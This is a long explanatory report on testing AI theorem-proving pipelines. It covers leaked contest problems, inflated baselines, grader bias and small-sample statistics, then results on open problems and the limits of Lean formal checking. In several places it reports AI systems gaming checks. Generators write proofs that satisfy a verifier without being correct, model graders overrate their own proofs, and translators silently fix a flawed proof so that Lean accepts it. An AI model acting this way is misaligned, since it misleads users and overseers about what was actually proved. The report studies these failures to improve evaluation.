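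One explanation for the gap uses the problem of finding a route through a network. If a model can determine whether two points are directly connected, a simple program can find out whether any route exists between them by calling the model repeatedly and keeping a list of the points reached so far. Under a widely held conjecture in complexity theory, a model of fixed depth cannot do this for every network in one pass, even with a short chain of reasoning.

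Longer reasoning can make up for this. Gai and colleagues trained models to write out more of the intermediate steps on an arithmetic task. With enough steps, a single model outperformed a shorter-reasoning model that had a search program and a verifier. Their experiments used small models and problems with final answers, so they don't show how much of a proof pipeline a frontier model could replace. They do suggest that the next single model will replace more of today's pipeline if it is larger or reasons for longer than if it is the same model trained on better proofs.

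## How to tell real ability from leaked test problems

A benchmark score helps a buyer only if the pipeline will do about as well on problems that are new to it. The pipeline may do worse if test problems, their solutions or close variants leaked to a model before the test, because the model may have reproduced a proof instead of finding one. Some common testing practices can also inflate a score, or the gain over a baseline, without any leak.

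### How a score can come out too high

Test problems leak most directly through the training data. *MathArena* (2025), which introduced a testing platform of the same name, found significant contamination of the 2024 AIME in most leading models. A new contest can have a milder form of the problem. Huang and Yang note, citing the same team's work, that eight of the 30 problems in the 2025 AIME had close analogues online beforehand. If a model solved all eight by adapting what it had seen, and 60% of the other 22, it would score 71%, although it would get only 60% on entirely new problems. This is less of a risk with the IMO, because its organisers try to filter out proposals that resemble known problems.

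Test problems can also leak into training through a large crawl of contest problems, such as the one that Shao and colleagues collected from Art of Problem Solving. They tested DeepSeekMath-V2 on IMO 2025, CMO 2024, Putnam 2024 and the 2024 IMO Shortlist. These problems are the same kind as those in the crawl, and all are older than the model. The paper gives no date for the crawl and describes no step that removed test problems from it, so a reader can't rule out that some were included.

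The crawl could inflate test scores even if it collected no solutions. If a test problem is in the training set, the generator writes many proofs of it during training and is rewarded for those the verifier scores highly. Moshkov and colleagues also trained on problems from Art of Problem Solving, but they released their training data, so outsiders can search it for test problems. Their main test was also a contest held after training.

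Developers can also fit a system to a test without training on it. Suppose ten versions of a prompt are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points. On average, the highest-scoring version will look about 8 points better than it is. When Dang and colleagues varied the number of rounds of claim-testing, three rounds scored highest, at 58.1%, but ten runs of their standard three-round pipeline averaged only about 53%.

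Choosing a model by its benchmark score also inflates its scores on that benchmark. Moshkov and colleagues picked their imitation-trained version of Nemotron by its results on 133 problems, some of them from IMO-ProofBench. A later score for that version on IMO-ProofBench would be slightly too high, even if none of the problems were in its training data.

A gain also looks larger if the baseline is too low. MathArena's Apex set consists of 12 problems that four leading models had each failed in all four attempts. A model with a 30% chance of solving a problem will fail four times in a row 24% of the time. If such a problem enters the set, the model's recorded score on it is 0, but running the model again would score 30% on average. Comparing a pipeline built on that model with the recorded score would therefore overstate the pipeline's gain on that problem by an average of 30 points. The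 30 problems on which Moshkov and colleagues compared their models have a mild form of this bias, since ten were included because the original Nemotron had found no accepted proof in a preliminary run.

Technical faults can also lower a baseline. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) describe several from their work on MathArena. They had limited every model to 20 tool uses on a set of programming problems. Raising the limit to 200 increased DeepSeek-V3.2's score from 25% to 50%. A pipeline that happened to avoid such a limit would get credit for the whole difference.

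Another mistake is to choose the best attempt after seeing the grades. In *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents*, the software company Cline tested several models on the 2026 IMO and kept each model's best score on each problem. A model with a 30% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts, but a user with a new problem has no grades to show which attempt is correct. The price in the title also leaves out the cost of every run except the best one.

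The choice of judge can also affect a comparison. DeepSeek's own verifier graded the proofs in two of Shao and colleagues' comparisons, including the one in which DeepSeekMath-V2 beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Unlike the other two models, DeepSeekMath-V2 was trained to satisfy that kind of verifier. Its lead may be real, but this comparison can't distinguish better proofs from proofs that suit the grader.

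### Huang and Yang's gain on IMO 2025

The best-known gain from a pipeline is a good test case for these concerns. Huang and Yang measured it by comparing their pipeline's scores with those that MathArena's human graders gave to the best of each model's 32 solutions.

| Model | Best of 32 | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.6% | 85.7% |
| Grok-4 | 21.4% | 85.7% |
| GPT-5 | 38.1% | 85.7% |

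Five complete solutions are worth 35 of the 42 marks (83.3%), so a score of 85.7% implies one more mark on the sixth problem. Huang and Yang offer the full proofs as their main evidence and name no outside graders.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 came out before the contest, so their training data can't have included the problems. Leakage therefore can't explain those two models' gains, though it may have contributed to the gains for GPT-5, which came out after the contest.

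The first experiments had another kind of leak, though. Huang and Yang gave Gemini hints on two problems, suggesting induction for Problem 1 and analytic geometry for Problem 2. They argued that such general hints only shorten the search. But a one-word hint from someone who knows a solution can rule out many dead ends, and without those two problems the early result was three out of six. They later removed the hints, changed nothing else and got correct proofs of both problems, using more computation. This supports their view that the hints weren't essential, and the final scores don't depend on them.

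The number of attempts is harder to assess. Huang and Yang ran the loop "some number of times" for each problem but don't report how many. Dang and colleagues estimate that a typical run takes about 20 rounds, each with one call to check the proof and one to revise it. At Gemini's limit of 32,768 reasoning tokens per call, one run uses at most 1.3 million tokens, similar to the baseline's maximum of 1.05 million for 32 separate solutions. Ten runs could use about 12 times as many tokens as the baseline.

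The contest's problems were also uneven in difficulty. According to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), five of the six were no harder than problems AI systems could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything they had solved. Google's and OpenAI's systems solved the same five. A moderately good system and a very good one can both solve five problems on such a contest, so the identical results for the three models are weak evidence of how strong the pipeline is with each.

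Better evidence came from the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students (IMC), which has ten proof problems. MathArena independently ran Huang and Yang's public code with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and members of its team graded the proofs. The pipeline scored 94.5%, which would have placed third among 434 human participants. The comparison score was 57.7%, or 92nd place. The contest took place after the model and the code were released, so its problems could not have been in the training data or the prompts.

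Huang and Yang describe the 57.7% as the score of the base model alone, but Dekoninck and colleagues say that the Gemini 2.5 Pro baseline at this contest was the best of 32 solutions. If both refer to the same result, the pipeline beat a stronger baseline than Huang and Yang suggest.

On the harder problems of IMO-ProofBench Advanced, the pipeline beat a single call to the same model by only 7 points, compared with 37 points at the IMC and 54 at the IMO. The pipeline evidently helps most on problems just beyond what the model can solve in one call. The difference may also reflect how the runs were chosen, because the proof submitted for each ProofBench problem was the first one the verifier accepted, even if it was wrong.

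### Does leakage cancel out?

Huang and Yang argue that if GPT-5 had already seen the problems, this would have raised the baseline as well as the pipeline's score, so the difference between the two would still measure what the pipeline adds. That would be right if leakage added the same number of points to both scores, but a pipeline can amplify the effect of slight memorization and so raise its own score by more than the baseline.

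Let q be the chance that one attempt produces a correct proof. If the verifier always recognises such a proof and never accepts a wrong one, the chance of success in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

The table compares a single call with 20 attempts at a problem that the model could hardly ever solve without help.

| What the model remembers | Single call | 20 attempts | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
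| Nothing | 0.1% | 2% | 2 points |
| A proof that surfaces in 5% of attempts | 5% | 64% | 59 points |
| A proof that surfaces in 95% of attempts | 95% | almost 100% | 5 points |

The faint memory adds about 5 points to the baseline and 62 to the pipeline, so nearly all of the apparent gain comes from the leak. A strong memory instead leaves the pipeline almost nothing to add and can hide a real gain on other problems.

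The leak may also help the verifier. If the verifier shares the generator's weights and has partly memorised the solution, it is like a grader with a reference solution, and may recognise the right proof more reliably than it would on a new problem.

Huang and Yang's baseline is less exposed to this than a single call. If q is 5%, at least one of 32 solutions contains the memorised proof 81% of the time, but the baseline still has to select it. If the model chose at random, its score would stay at 5%. If it always recognised the proof, its score would be 81%, higher than the pipeline's 64%. Whether leakage cancels out depends on how well each system selects and how many attempts it gets.

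The same arithmetic applies to a model that has a 5% chance of finding a proof by itself, but then the pipeline's gain is real and should carry over to similar problems. We can't tell the two cases apart from a score on old problems, so the IMC result is better evidence for the pipeline than GPT-5's rise from 38.1% to 85.7%.

### What each check can show

#### Later contests and unpublished problems

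Testing a model on a contest held after its training ended rules out leakage of the exact problems. The training data may still contain close analogues, as the 2025 AIME showed, and people who have read the solutions may still give the model hints. The developers also have to freeze their prompts before the contest, because otherwise they can adjust the system until it solves the new problems.

Newly written problems also guard against leaks. Moshkov and colleagues worked with Titu Andreescu, a well-known olympiad author, to create 200 unpublished problems. They have since released the problems, so the protection now holds only for models trained before the release. A private test stays unseen for longer, but *MathArena* objects that outsiders then can't check the results. Tests can also use unsolved problems, which have no known solutions to leak.

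Another approach is to keep replacing the test. MathArena now draws new questions from recent research papers every month. A model that had memorised old questions should do worse on editions published after its release. Dekoninck and colleagues report that models' scores on editions from before and after their release are almost always very consistent, which suggests that leakage has had little effect on these tests so far.

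#### Altered problems

Changing a problem slightly can reveal whether a model remembers the original. For example, the answer to "Is n² + n + 41 prime for every n from 1 to 39?" is yes. The answer becomes no if the range extends to 40. It is also no if 17 replaces 41, because n = 16 then gives 289, which is 17². A model that relies on memory will tend to keep answering yes.

The altered version has to be about as hard as the original, or a lower score may only reflect the extra difficulty. A model trained before the original was published can serve as a control, and should do equally well on both versions. A newer model that does much better on the original was probably trained on it.

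MathArena's BrokenArXiv test gives models false statements to prove. In the first editions, another model created these statements by altering true results from recent papers. Since August 2026, the test has used earlier conjectures and claims that a recent paper refutes. The judge doesn't need to check the mathematics, because any claimed proof must be wrong. GPT-6 Astra gave 168 responses to the August edition and never claimed a proof. It identified the statement as false in 77 responses and wrote that it couldn't prove the statement in the other 91.

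Asking a pipeline to prove false statements tests honesty more than memory, but it could be very useful to developers. Every proof the verifier accepted would be a false accept, so developers could count these errors without paying an expert to read the proofs.

#### Equal-compute baselines

A baseline given as many tokens as the pipeline has a similar number of chances to produce a memorised proof. For a fair comparison, it also needs an equally good way of recognising that proof. Dang and colleagues' equal-budget test of their claim-testing stage met both conditions. Leakage can't easily explain the 21-point gap between the two versions, since both could draw on the same memorised proofs.

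Comparing two pipelines that use the same model can be informative even if their budgets differ, but it shows less than it would with equal budgets. The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) tests each of five models in two harnesses (the software that runs a model and manages its work). One is the coding agent from the model's own developer, and the other is AutoFyn. On the 2026 IMO problems, GLM 5.2 averaged 20.7 marks out of 42 in its developer's agent and 32.0 in AutoFyn. The contest took place after every model's training cutoff, so leakage is unlikely to explain the gain, but extra computation could explain part of it.

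#### Blind human grading

Human grading can correct for a lenient verifier, but it can't detect leakage, because a memorised proof may be correct. Blind grading also prevents graders' opinions of particular systems from affecting the marks. At Putnam 2025, the official graders knew that some solutions came from AI systems, but not which system had written which solution. At the 2025 Miklós Schweitzer contest, a Hungarian competition for university students, the organisers didn't tell the graders that an AI system had taken part.

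Language models are a cheaper substitute for human graders, but their reliability varies. For the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), MathArena first had a model rewrite the proofs in a common format, which removes some of the surface cues that can mislead a grader. Three models then graded each proof with a detailed marking scheme, and MathArena's team reviewed the results by hand.

| Proofs written by | After human review | Graded by Gemini 3.1 Pro | Graded by Claude Opus 4.6 | Graded by GPT-5.4 |
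|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.8% | 95.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 85.7% | 80.4% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 66.1% | 58.9% | 47.0% |

Gemini and Claude each overrated their own proofs by 11 or 12 points. Gemini overrated Claude's proofs by 19 points, so a preference for their own work can't alone explain the inflated grades. Both overrated the proofs with the most faults by the most, so using either as a grader would make a weak system look closer to a strong one than it is.

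GPT-5.4's grades were almost the same as those after human review. This agreement is less impressive than it looks because the reviewers could read the models' explanations and, on the two geometry problems, assumed that the three models had together found every fault.

#### Internal and external grades

If a pipeline's internal grades are far above its external ones, its verifier is too lenient or its generator is producing proofs that satisfy the verifier without being correct. For example, Huang and Yang's pipeline accepted 28 proofs on ProofBench, most of them wrong. Dang and colleagues suggest treating a gap between automatic and human grades as a possible sign of these problems. They had experts grade two full runs of their pipeline blind, and the experts' grades closely matched the automatic grader's.

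A small gap doesn't rule out leakage, however. Both graders will accept a correct proof that the model has memorised.

### Contest results since November 2025

Several contests held since DeepSeekMath-V2 came out provide a fresher test of pipelines and single models. Dekoninck and colleagues arranged for the Putnam organisers to grade AI solutions in December 2025 and ran the USAMO test themselves. The company Axiom separately took part in the Putnam with a system that writes formal proofs, which it describes in *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026).

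| Contest | System | Result | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale in DeepSeekMath-V2's pipeline | 86% | Official graders |
| Putnam 2025 | AxiomProver | 12 of 12 problems, 8 in the time allowed | Formal proof checker |
| USAMO 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 98.2% | Three models, then human review |
| USAMO 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.7% | Three models, then human review |
| IMO 2026 | NVIDIA's pipeline | 30 of 42 marks | Official graders |
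| IMO 2026 | GLM 5.2 in AutoFyn | 32.0 of 42 marks | Another model, reviewed by three IMO medallists |

The 86% score at the Putnam would have ranked among the top three human participants. DeepSeekMath-V2 itself scored 98.3% on the 2024 Putnam, which was about a year old when the model came out. The difference of 12 percentage points equals about one and a half problems. Leaked 2024 problems could explain some of it, but so could a harder contest, stricter official graders, a different model or a smaller search. The 86% score does show that most of the ability carried over to problems that could not have leaked.

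Single models have improved quickly on such contests. The best model available before USAMO 2025 scored just under 5% on it, and GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% on USAMO 2026. A contest can therefore become too easy to measure what a pipeline adds. At IMO 2026, Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems in both harnesses in the *AutoFyn Technical Report*, so AutoFyn had no room to improve its score. GPT-5.6 Sol gained only 2.0 marks with AutoFyn.

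High contest scores don't carry over to all kinds of proof. Kong and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and found that it scored 64.5% on 200 undergraduate problems and 48.9% on 45 problems at the level of doctoral exams. Many of these problems came from textbooks and old exams, which may well have been in its training data. If so, exposure to the source was not enough to produce a proof that the study's strict verifier would accept.

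At IMO 2026, NVIDIA's pipeline got full marks on Problems 1, 2, 4 and 5 and one mark each on Problems 3 and 6. All the submitted proofs were ready within 100 minutes, and the rest of the four and a half hours on each contest day brought no improvement. Moshkov and colleagues let the search continue afterwards, and after nearly eight and a half hours it produced a better proof for Problem 6. Independent mathematicians gave this proof four marks out of seven, which would have raised the total from 30 to 33, but they did not have the official marking scheme.

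NVIDIA's 30 marks and the 32.0 for GLM 5.2 are not directly comparable. AutoFyn's graders gave 7 for a complete proof and 0 if any essential step was missing. Under that rule, NVIDIA's two scores of 1 would become 0, and its total would be 28.

### How much a small test can show

Even without leakage, a score depends on which problems happen to be in the test. If each problem counts as solved or unsolved, the 95% margin of error is roughly

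1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the share solved and n is the number of problems. For 60% on 30 problems, this gives 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4/30) ≈ 0.175. The result is therefore 60% plus or minus about 18 points, so the system's true rate on problems of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 78%. Partial marks usually make the margin somewhat smaller.

| Problems in the test | Margin for a score of 60% |
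|---|---|
| 30 | ±18 points |
| 145 | ±8 points |
| 200 | ±7 points |
| 400 | ±5 points |

The formula is too rough for an IMO, which has only six problems. An exact calculation for five of six problems solved gives a range from 36% to almost 100%. Dekoninck and colleagues therefore use small proof contests to track the field's progress and advise against using them to rank models.

Running the system again doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from testing on only 30 problems. Dang and colleagues' ten runs gave an interval of 49.1% to 56.1%, but that interval covers only the average for those 30 problems. The average for a different 30 could fall well outside it.

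Testing many proofs of only a few problems can also leave a wide margin of error. Moshkov and colleagues' verifier test used 300 attempted proofs of the same 30 problems, so they estimated the margin of error by resampling whole problems instead of individual proofs. Under their looser rule, the rate of false accepts was 17.0%, with a range of 6.5% to 27.9%.

Monthly tests have the same weakness. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model, scored 64.2% on MathArena's final-answer questions in September 2026 and 45.7% in October. Each edition has only about 50 questions, so the difference between two scores has a margin of error of about 19 points. The 18.5-point drop is just within that margin, so it could be chance rather than a sign that the September questions had leaked.

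Comparisons are more precise when both systems work on the same problems, because an easy set then helps both. The evidence for a difference comes from the problems that only one system solved. Suppose a pipeline solves 18 of 30 problems and its baseline solves 12. If the pipeline solves everything the baseline does and six more, a split this uneven would occur by chance only 3% of the time. If the pipeline alone solves 12 problems and the baseline alone solves six, the gain is still 20 points, but a split this uneven would occur by chance 24% of the time. The total scores are the same in both cases, so a paper should report the results for each problem.

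This makes several of the comparisons on IMO-ProofBench Advanced look weaker. Gemini Deep Think's lead over DeepSeekMath-V2 is about one problem out of 30, and Huang and Yang's pipeline beat a single call by the marks for about two problems. Neither difference is strong evidence of which system would do better on the next 30 problems. The gain of 37 points at the IMC is far larger, although that contest had only ten problems.

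### Checklist for a claimed gain

1. Did the contest take place after the model's training had ended and the developers had fixed the prompts? If not, did they search the training data for the test problems and close variants?
2. Did the baseline get the same model, the same number of tokens and an equally good way of choosing its best proof?
3. Did the system choose the proof to submit, or did a person choose it after seeing the grades?
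4. Who graded the proofs, and did the graders know which system had written them?
5. How many of the proofs that the verifier accepted were wrong?
6. How many problems did only the pipeline solve, and how many did only the baseline solve?
7. Has anyone outside the team found a similar gain on a second set of new problems?

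## Results on research problems and the place of formal proof checking

Tests can avoid leaked solutions by using problems that are unsolved or whose proofs are still private. A correct proof for such a problem is therefore stronger evidence of ability than a contest score.

The weakness of such tests is that a problem may be listed as "open" only because nobody has noticed its solution. An online index of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős listed 685 of its 1,105 entries as open at the end of October 2025. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) reports that GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems that the index had not marked as solved. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems, but *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) points out that one of them had already appeared in a 2012 Chinese team selection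 test. Such a solution may have been in a model's training data, and even if it wasn't, the model's proof isn't a new result.

### Aletheia and the Erdős problems

Aletheia is a research agent that Google DeepMind built on Gemini Deep Think. A generator writes a proof in ordinary language, a verifier checks it, and a reviser corrects it. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) says this loop repeats until the system reaches a reliable conclusion. Aletheia can also search the literature. In DeepSeek's pipeline, the generator also revises the proof.

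Its developers tried it on 700 Erdős problems listed as open. According to the survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026), it settled 13 of them, five with apparently new solutions and eight by finding existing solutions in the literature. Liu and Ju, Gao and colleagues (*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification*, 2026) both count four autonomous solutions. On either count, the new solutions cover less than 1% of the 700 problems.

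When correct proofs are this rare, a checker that accepts only a small share of wrong proofs can still accept more wrong proofs than correct ones. Aletheia's research results therefore still depended on human judgment. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) say in *Turing Agent* that experts assessed whether Aletheia's proofs would be publishable after minor revisions.

### First Proof

First Proof is a series of tests run by mathematicians, using problems that they and their colleagues have solved but not published. *First Proof* (2026), which introduced the series, notes that the tests cover only the last stage of research, after someone has worked out what the question is.

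In the first round, in February 2026, anyone could work on ten problems for a week before the solutions came out. According to Liu, a majority of assessors accepted six of Aletheia's solutions. This score is unofficial because the organisers graded no entries and did not check whether people had helped the systems. Expert reviewers judged that OpenAI's internal model had solved about five problems, but there is no public account of how the model worked, so that result can't be credited to a generate-and-verify pipeline.

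The second round, in June 2026, was much stricter. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe its design:

- Each problem had a human proof of at most eight pages, which another expert had checked.
- The organisers first tried candidate problems on several public models, through a service that kept no data. They dropped two problems whose answers followed quickly from published results.
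- They ran all four systems themselves, with a limit of 24 hours and no human help.
- Thirty experts graded the 39 solutions, two or three to each solution, without knowing which system had written it.

A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. A gap counted as minor if the referee was confident enough that a specialist could fix it without a second review. Seven of the ten problems got at least one passing solution.

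The best system was ProofCouncil, an academic pipeline built around GPT-5.5 Pro. Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues (2026), in *ProofCouncil*, count six passing solutions. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, reports six or seven, because some solutions were borderline between minor and major revisions.

ProofCouncil's generator, which Schmitt and colleagues call the author, writes and revises one proof. It can query a panel of other models or have an agent run calculations. The verifier, or critic, keeps a record of its exchanges with the author, which the system clears every three rounds. The system accepts a proof only if a new verifier without any such record also approves it.

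On Problem 10, the ordinary verifier accepted incomplete versions of the proof seven times, and the fresh verifier rejected them all. But on Problem 8, the pipeline accepted a proof that relied on a technical claim its cited references did not support. When Schmitt and colleagues later showed this proof to GPT-5.5 Pro, it partly identified the weak point but asked only for minor revisions. It recognised the gap as serious only after seeing the human solution, which a verifier working on an open problem would not have. On Problem 3, the verifier rejected every version, including the final one, which the referees passed.

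The third round, in October 2026, again used ten unpublished problems, with proofs of up to 12 pages. About 30 experts graded the anonymous solutions. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and a solution needed at least 0.5 to count as correct. Because scores could be negative, submitting nothing could be better than submitting a doubtful solution. Siege, a system from Anthropic, submitted solutions to only five of the ten problems and got three right.

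The table compares ProofCouncil with one call per problem to an OpenAI model, using costs from First Proof (2026). The model was GPT-5.5 Pro in June and GPT-6 Astra in October.

| | Problems solved, June | Cost, June | Problems solved, October | Cost, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 6 or 7 | $3,200 | 9 | $1,888 |
| Single call | 4 or 5 | $117 | 7 | $36 |

In October, the two additional solutions cost about $926 each, while the single calls cost about $5 per solution. A lead of two problems out of ten could easily be due to chance, though ProofCouncil had a similar lead in both rounds. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of checking, because ProofCouncil's October version could call several other models, including a Pro version of Astra, and it cost about as much as 50 sets of single calls.

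Unpublished problems can also be closely related to published results. Three systems solved Problem 2 in June, all by adapting the proof of a related theorem that the problem's author had published. Several solutions reused the author's terminology and even the labels in the earlier paper without citing it. The referees also complained that the systems often explained routine steps in detail but skipped the hardest ones, or cited papers that did not contain the claimed results. A verifier for research proofs therefore has to look up references as well as check the argument.

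### OSVerify on papers and open conjectures

Nie and colleagues also ran OSVerify, their system for proposing errors and then validating each one, on 11 OpenAI preprints that each claimed to solve a central problem in its field. It found nontrivial mistakes in all 11, which human experts confirmed. The main conclusions still held after the mistakes were corrected.

This is good evidence that a model verifier can find real errors in research papers. It doesn't give an error rate, because Nie and colleagues don't report how many false objections the experts read or how many mistakes OSVerify missed. The results also show why a research verifier should list the mistakes it finds rather than only accept or reject a paper. Rejecting all 11 papers would have discarded 11 sound main results, whereas a list lets someone correct the mistakes.

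A paper proving the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem open for over 50 years, had gone through human checking and 12 rounds of review by leading AI models before OSVerify found a mistake they had all missed. According to Liu, who helped develop OSVerify, it ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, while the earlier reviewers included the newer GPT-6 Astra. The system's search method may therefore have mattered more than the strength of the model, although one mistake in one paper can't establish that.

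Nie and colleagues also used OSVerify as the verifier in a system that searches for proofs. The generator came from Rethlas, a pipeline by Ju and colleagues that can search millions of published mathematical statements. Rethlas's own verifier checks whether each cited theorem exists and applies in the new setting. This kind of check would help with the faulty citations in First Proof.

Together, the two systems proved three open statements in relative Langlands duality. This is a recent part of the Langlands programme, a network of conjectures linking number theory with other areas of mathematics. Two of the statements are that an object called the Plancherel algebra has a regularity property called flatness, and that the order of multiplication in it doesn't matter. The third is a related identity that mathematicians had proved only under extra assumptions.

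OSVerify supplied feedback during the search and passed the final proofs, which human experts then confirmed. The pipeline used no formal proof checker. These results show that generate-and-verify systems can contribute to current research, but not how much of the success came from OSVerify, because no comparable run used a simpler verifier.

### What Lean settles

Lean is a programming language for mathematics, in which people or AI systems write definitions, statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules. If a proof with no missing steps or extra assumptions passes, the formal statement is true unless the kernel has a bug. Lean had such a bug in 2026, but running several independently written checkers reduces this risk.

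Unlike Lean, a model verifier can't guarantee that a proof is valid, because it may miss the same flaw in every check. A confident tone or a plausible summary also doesn't affect Lean's result. But Lean checks the proof only against the statement it is given, which may not mean what the mathematician intended.

Suppose the intended claim is that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 1 to 39, which is true. A translator could get the condition on n wrong in several ways.

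| Condition in the formal statement | Can a proof pass? | What the proof would show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ≤ n ≤ 39 | Yes | The intended claim |
| 1 ≤ n ≤ 10 | Yes | A weaker claim |
| n ≤ 1 and n ≥ 39 | Yes | Nothing useful, because no such n exists |
| 1 ≤ n ≤ 40 | No | Not applicable, because n = 40 gives 41² |

The mistake in the last row prevents a proof, so someone will probably notice it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, gives the example of a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false because it allows the numbers to be 0. The two mistakes in the middle rows are more dangerous because Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong claim.

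How hard a statement is to check depends on its definitions. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, needs few that Lean's main mathematics library doesn't already have. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved it and released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean code. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) reports that dozens of people rebuilt the proof within a day and that two Lean organisations certified both the statement and the proof, so no journal referee had to read it.

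Other statements need far more reading. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetry. The definitions needed to understand the theorem's formal statement take up about 5,600 lines of code. As of mid-November 2026, the blog post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most complicated of them.

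#### A correct formal proof of an incorrect written one

Even with the right statement, a Lean proof doesn't show that the written proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, asked GPT-6 Astra to translate a proof that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 for every x ≥ −1.

The written proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because it gives −1 instead of 1 at x = 0. The model replaced it with the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a Lean proof that passed. The theorem is true, but Lean checked a corrected version instead of the written proof it was supposed to check.

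In research, too, Lean code can prove a weaker result than the one in the written proof. OpenAI published a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. One estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, whereas the closest result in the Lean code requires five and is therefore weaker. Bastounis and colleagues say that Lean hasn't confirmed the paper's estimate, but they don't claim the estimate is wrong.

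Translation into Lean may be least faithful where a written proof contains an error. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs step by step. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) but for 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%). Lean often could not process an incorrect step as written, so the system changed the step until the code worked, which removed the student's mistake.

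### OpenAI's October 2026 release

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers reporting results on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) say in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI's model had tried about 4,000 problems. Around 45% of the papers came with some Lean code.

*Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes OpenAI's results to an internal model and puts the average computation per result at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The agent may have checked its own work, but OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. Because OpenAI has not described a generate-and-verify pipeline behind these results, they are not evidence for such pipelines.

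OpenAI withdrew three papers for errors within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three had Lean code. OpenAI had warned in the release notes that some of the unformalised results "could have issues", according to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026). By 10 October, OpenAI had also repaired 14 other proofs.

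Some papers had Lean code that did not check their main result, so a reader who saw only that a paper "has Lean code" could easily think that its main theorem had been verified. According to the Xena blog post, about 38 of the 290 theorems with code had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1960, in full generality, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, and the post gives no reason to expect the remaining statements to be wrong.

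Some of the most important results are easier to trust. One paper proves a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, excluding zeros of the zeta function from part of the region where they could lie. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function, so Leech and colleagues see little room for a mismatch between the statement and the intended theorem. A full proof of the hypothesis six weeks later made this result less important, but the paper is still a good example of a long proof whose statement an expert can check quickly.

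### What is left for a model verifier

If formal checking no longer takes much effort or compute, a pipeline won't need a vote of 64 model verdicts to decide whether a finished proof is valid. It will still need a model verifier earlier in the process, because most of what a generator writes during a search is unfinished. Lean can check a precise lemma, but not whether a rough plan is promising or which of several ideas deserves more work.

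A formalisation can fail because the proof is wrong, the translation is poor, or the system ran out of time. OpenAI's release included 121 problems in theoretical computer science, 22 of which had no complete Lean proof. Chen and colleagues later completed three of these with cheaper models, and one of the three proofs needed about a hundred additional lemmas. A generator that had treated the missing formal proofs as a sign of error might have abandoned three correct results. An objection in ordinary language, by contrast, can identify the step that seems wrong and give the reason.

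Ju and colleagues check proofs first in prose and then in Lean. Rethlas writes and revises a proof in prose until its verifier accepts it. A second system, Archon, then translates the proof into Lean and fills in the remaining gaps. With this pipeline, they solved an open problem in algebra from 2014 and formally verified the solution with almost no human involvement. The pipeline can tolerate some false acceptances from the prose verifier because Lean catches them later. False rejections do more harm because a rejected proof never reaches Lean.

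Model verifiers are also useful for checking the written papers that mathematicians read. A Lean certificate can establish that a theorem is true without showing that the written explanation is correct or helping anyone understand the theorem. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman argues that accepting a theorem because it passes Lean's check is still basically an appeal to authority. A verifier such as OSVerify can find mistakes in the written argument, but a person still has to decide whether the argument explains enough.

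The hardest remaining task may be checking that the formal statement matches the original question. Chen and colleagues tested their translation system on 143 statements from theoretical computer science. Nearly all the translations compiled in Lean, but only 57 to 62% were faithful to the original.

A model can check whether a formal statement matches the step it is meant to represent, much as it would check a proof. In *FaithSieve* (2026), the model checks whether the two involve the same objects, whether each implication runs in the right direction, and whether the assumptions and conclusions have kept their roles. It scores each aspect from 0 to 1, and a translation with a good total still fails if a critical aspect scores too low. This prevents an otherwise accurate translation from passing with, say, a reversed implication.

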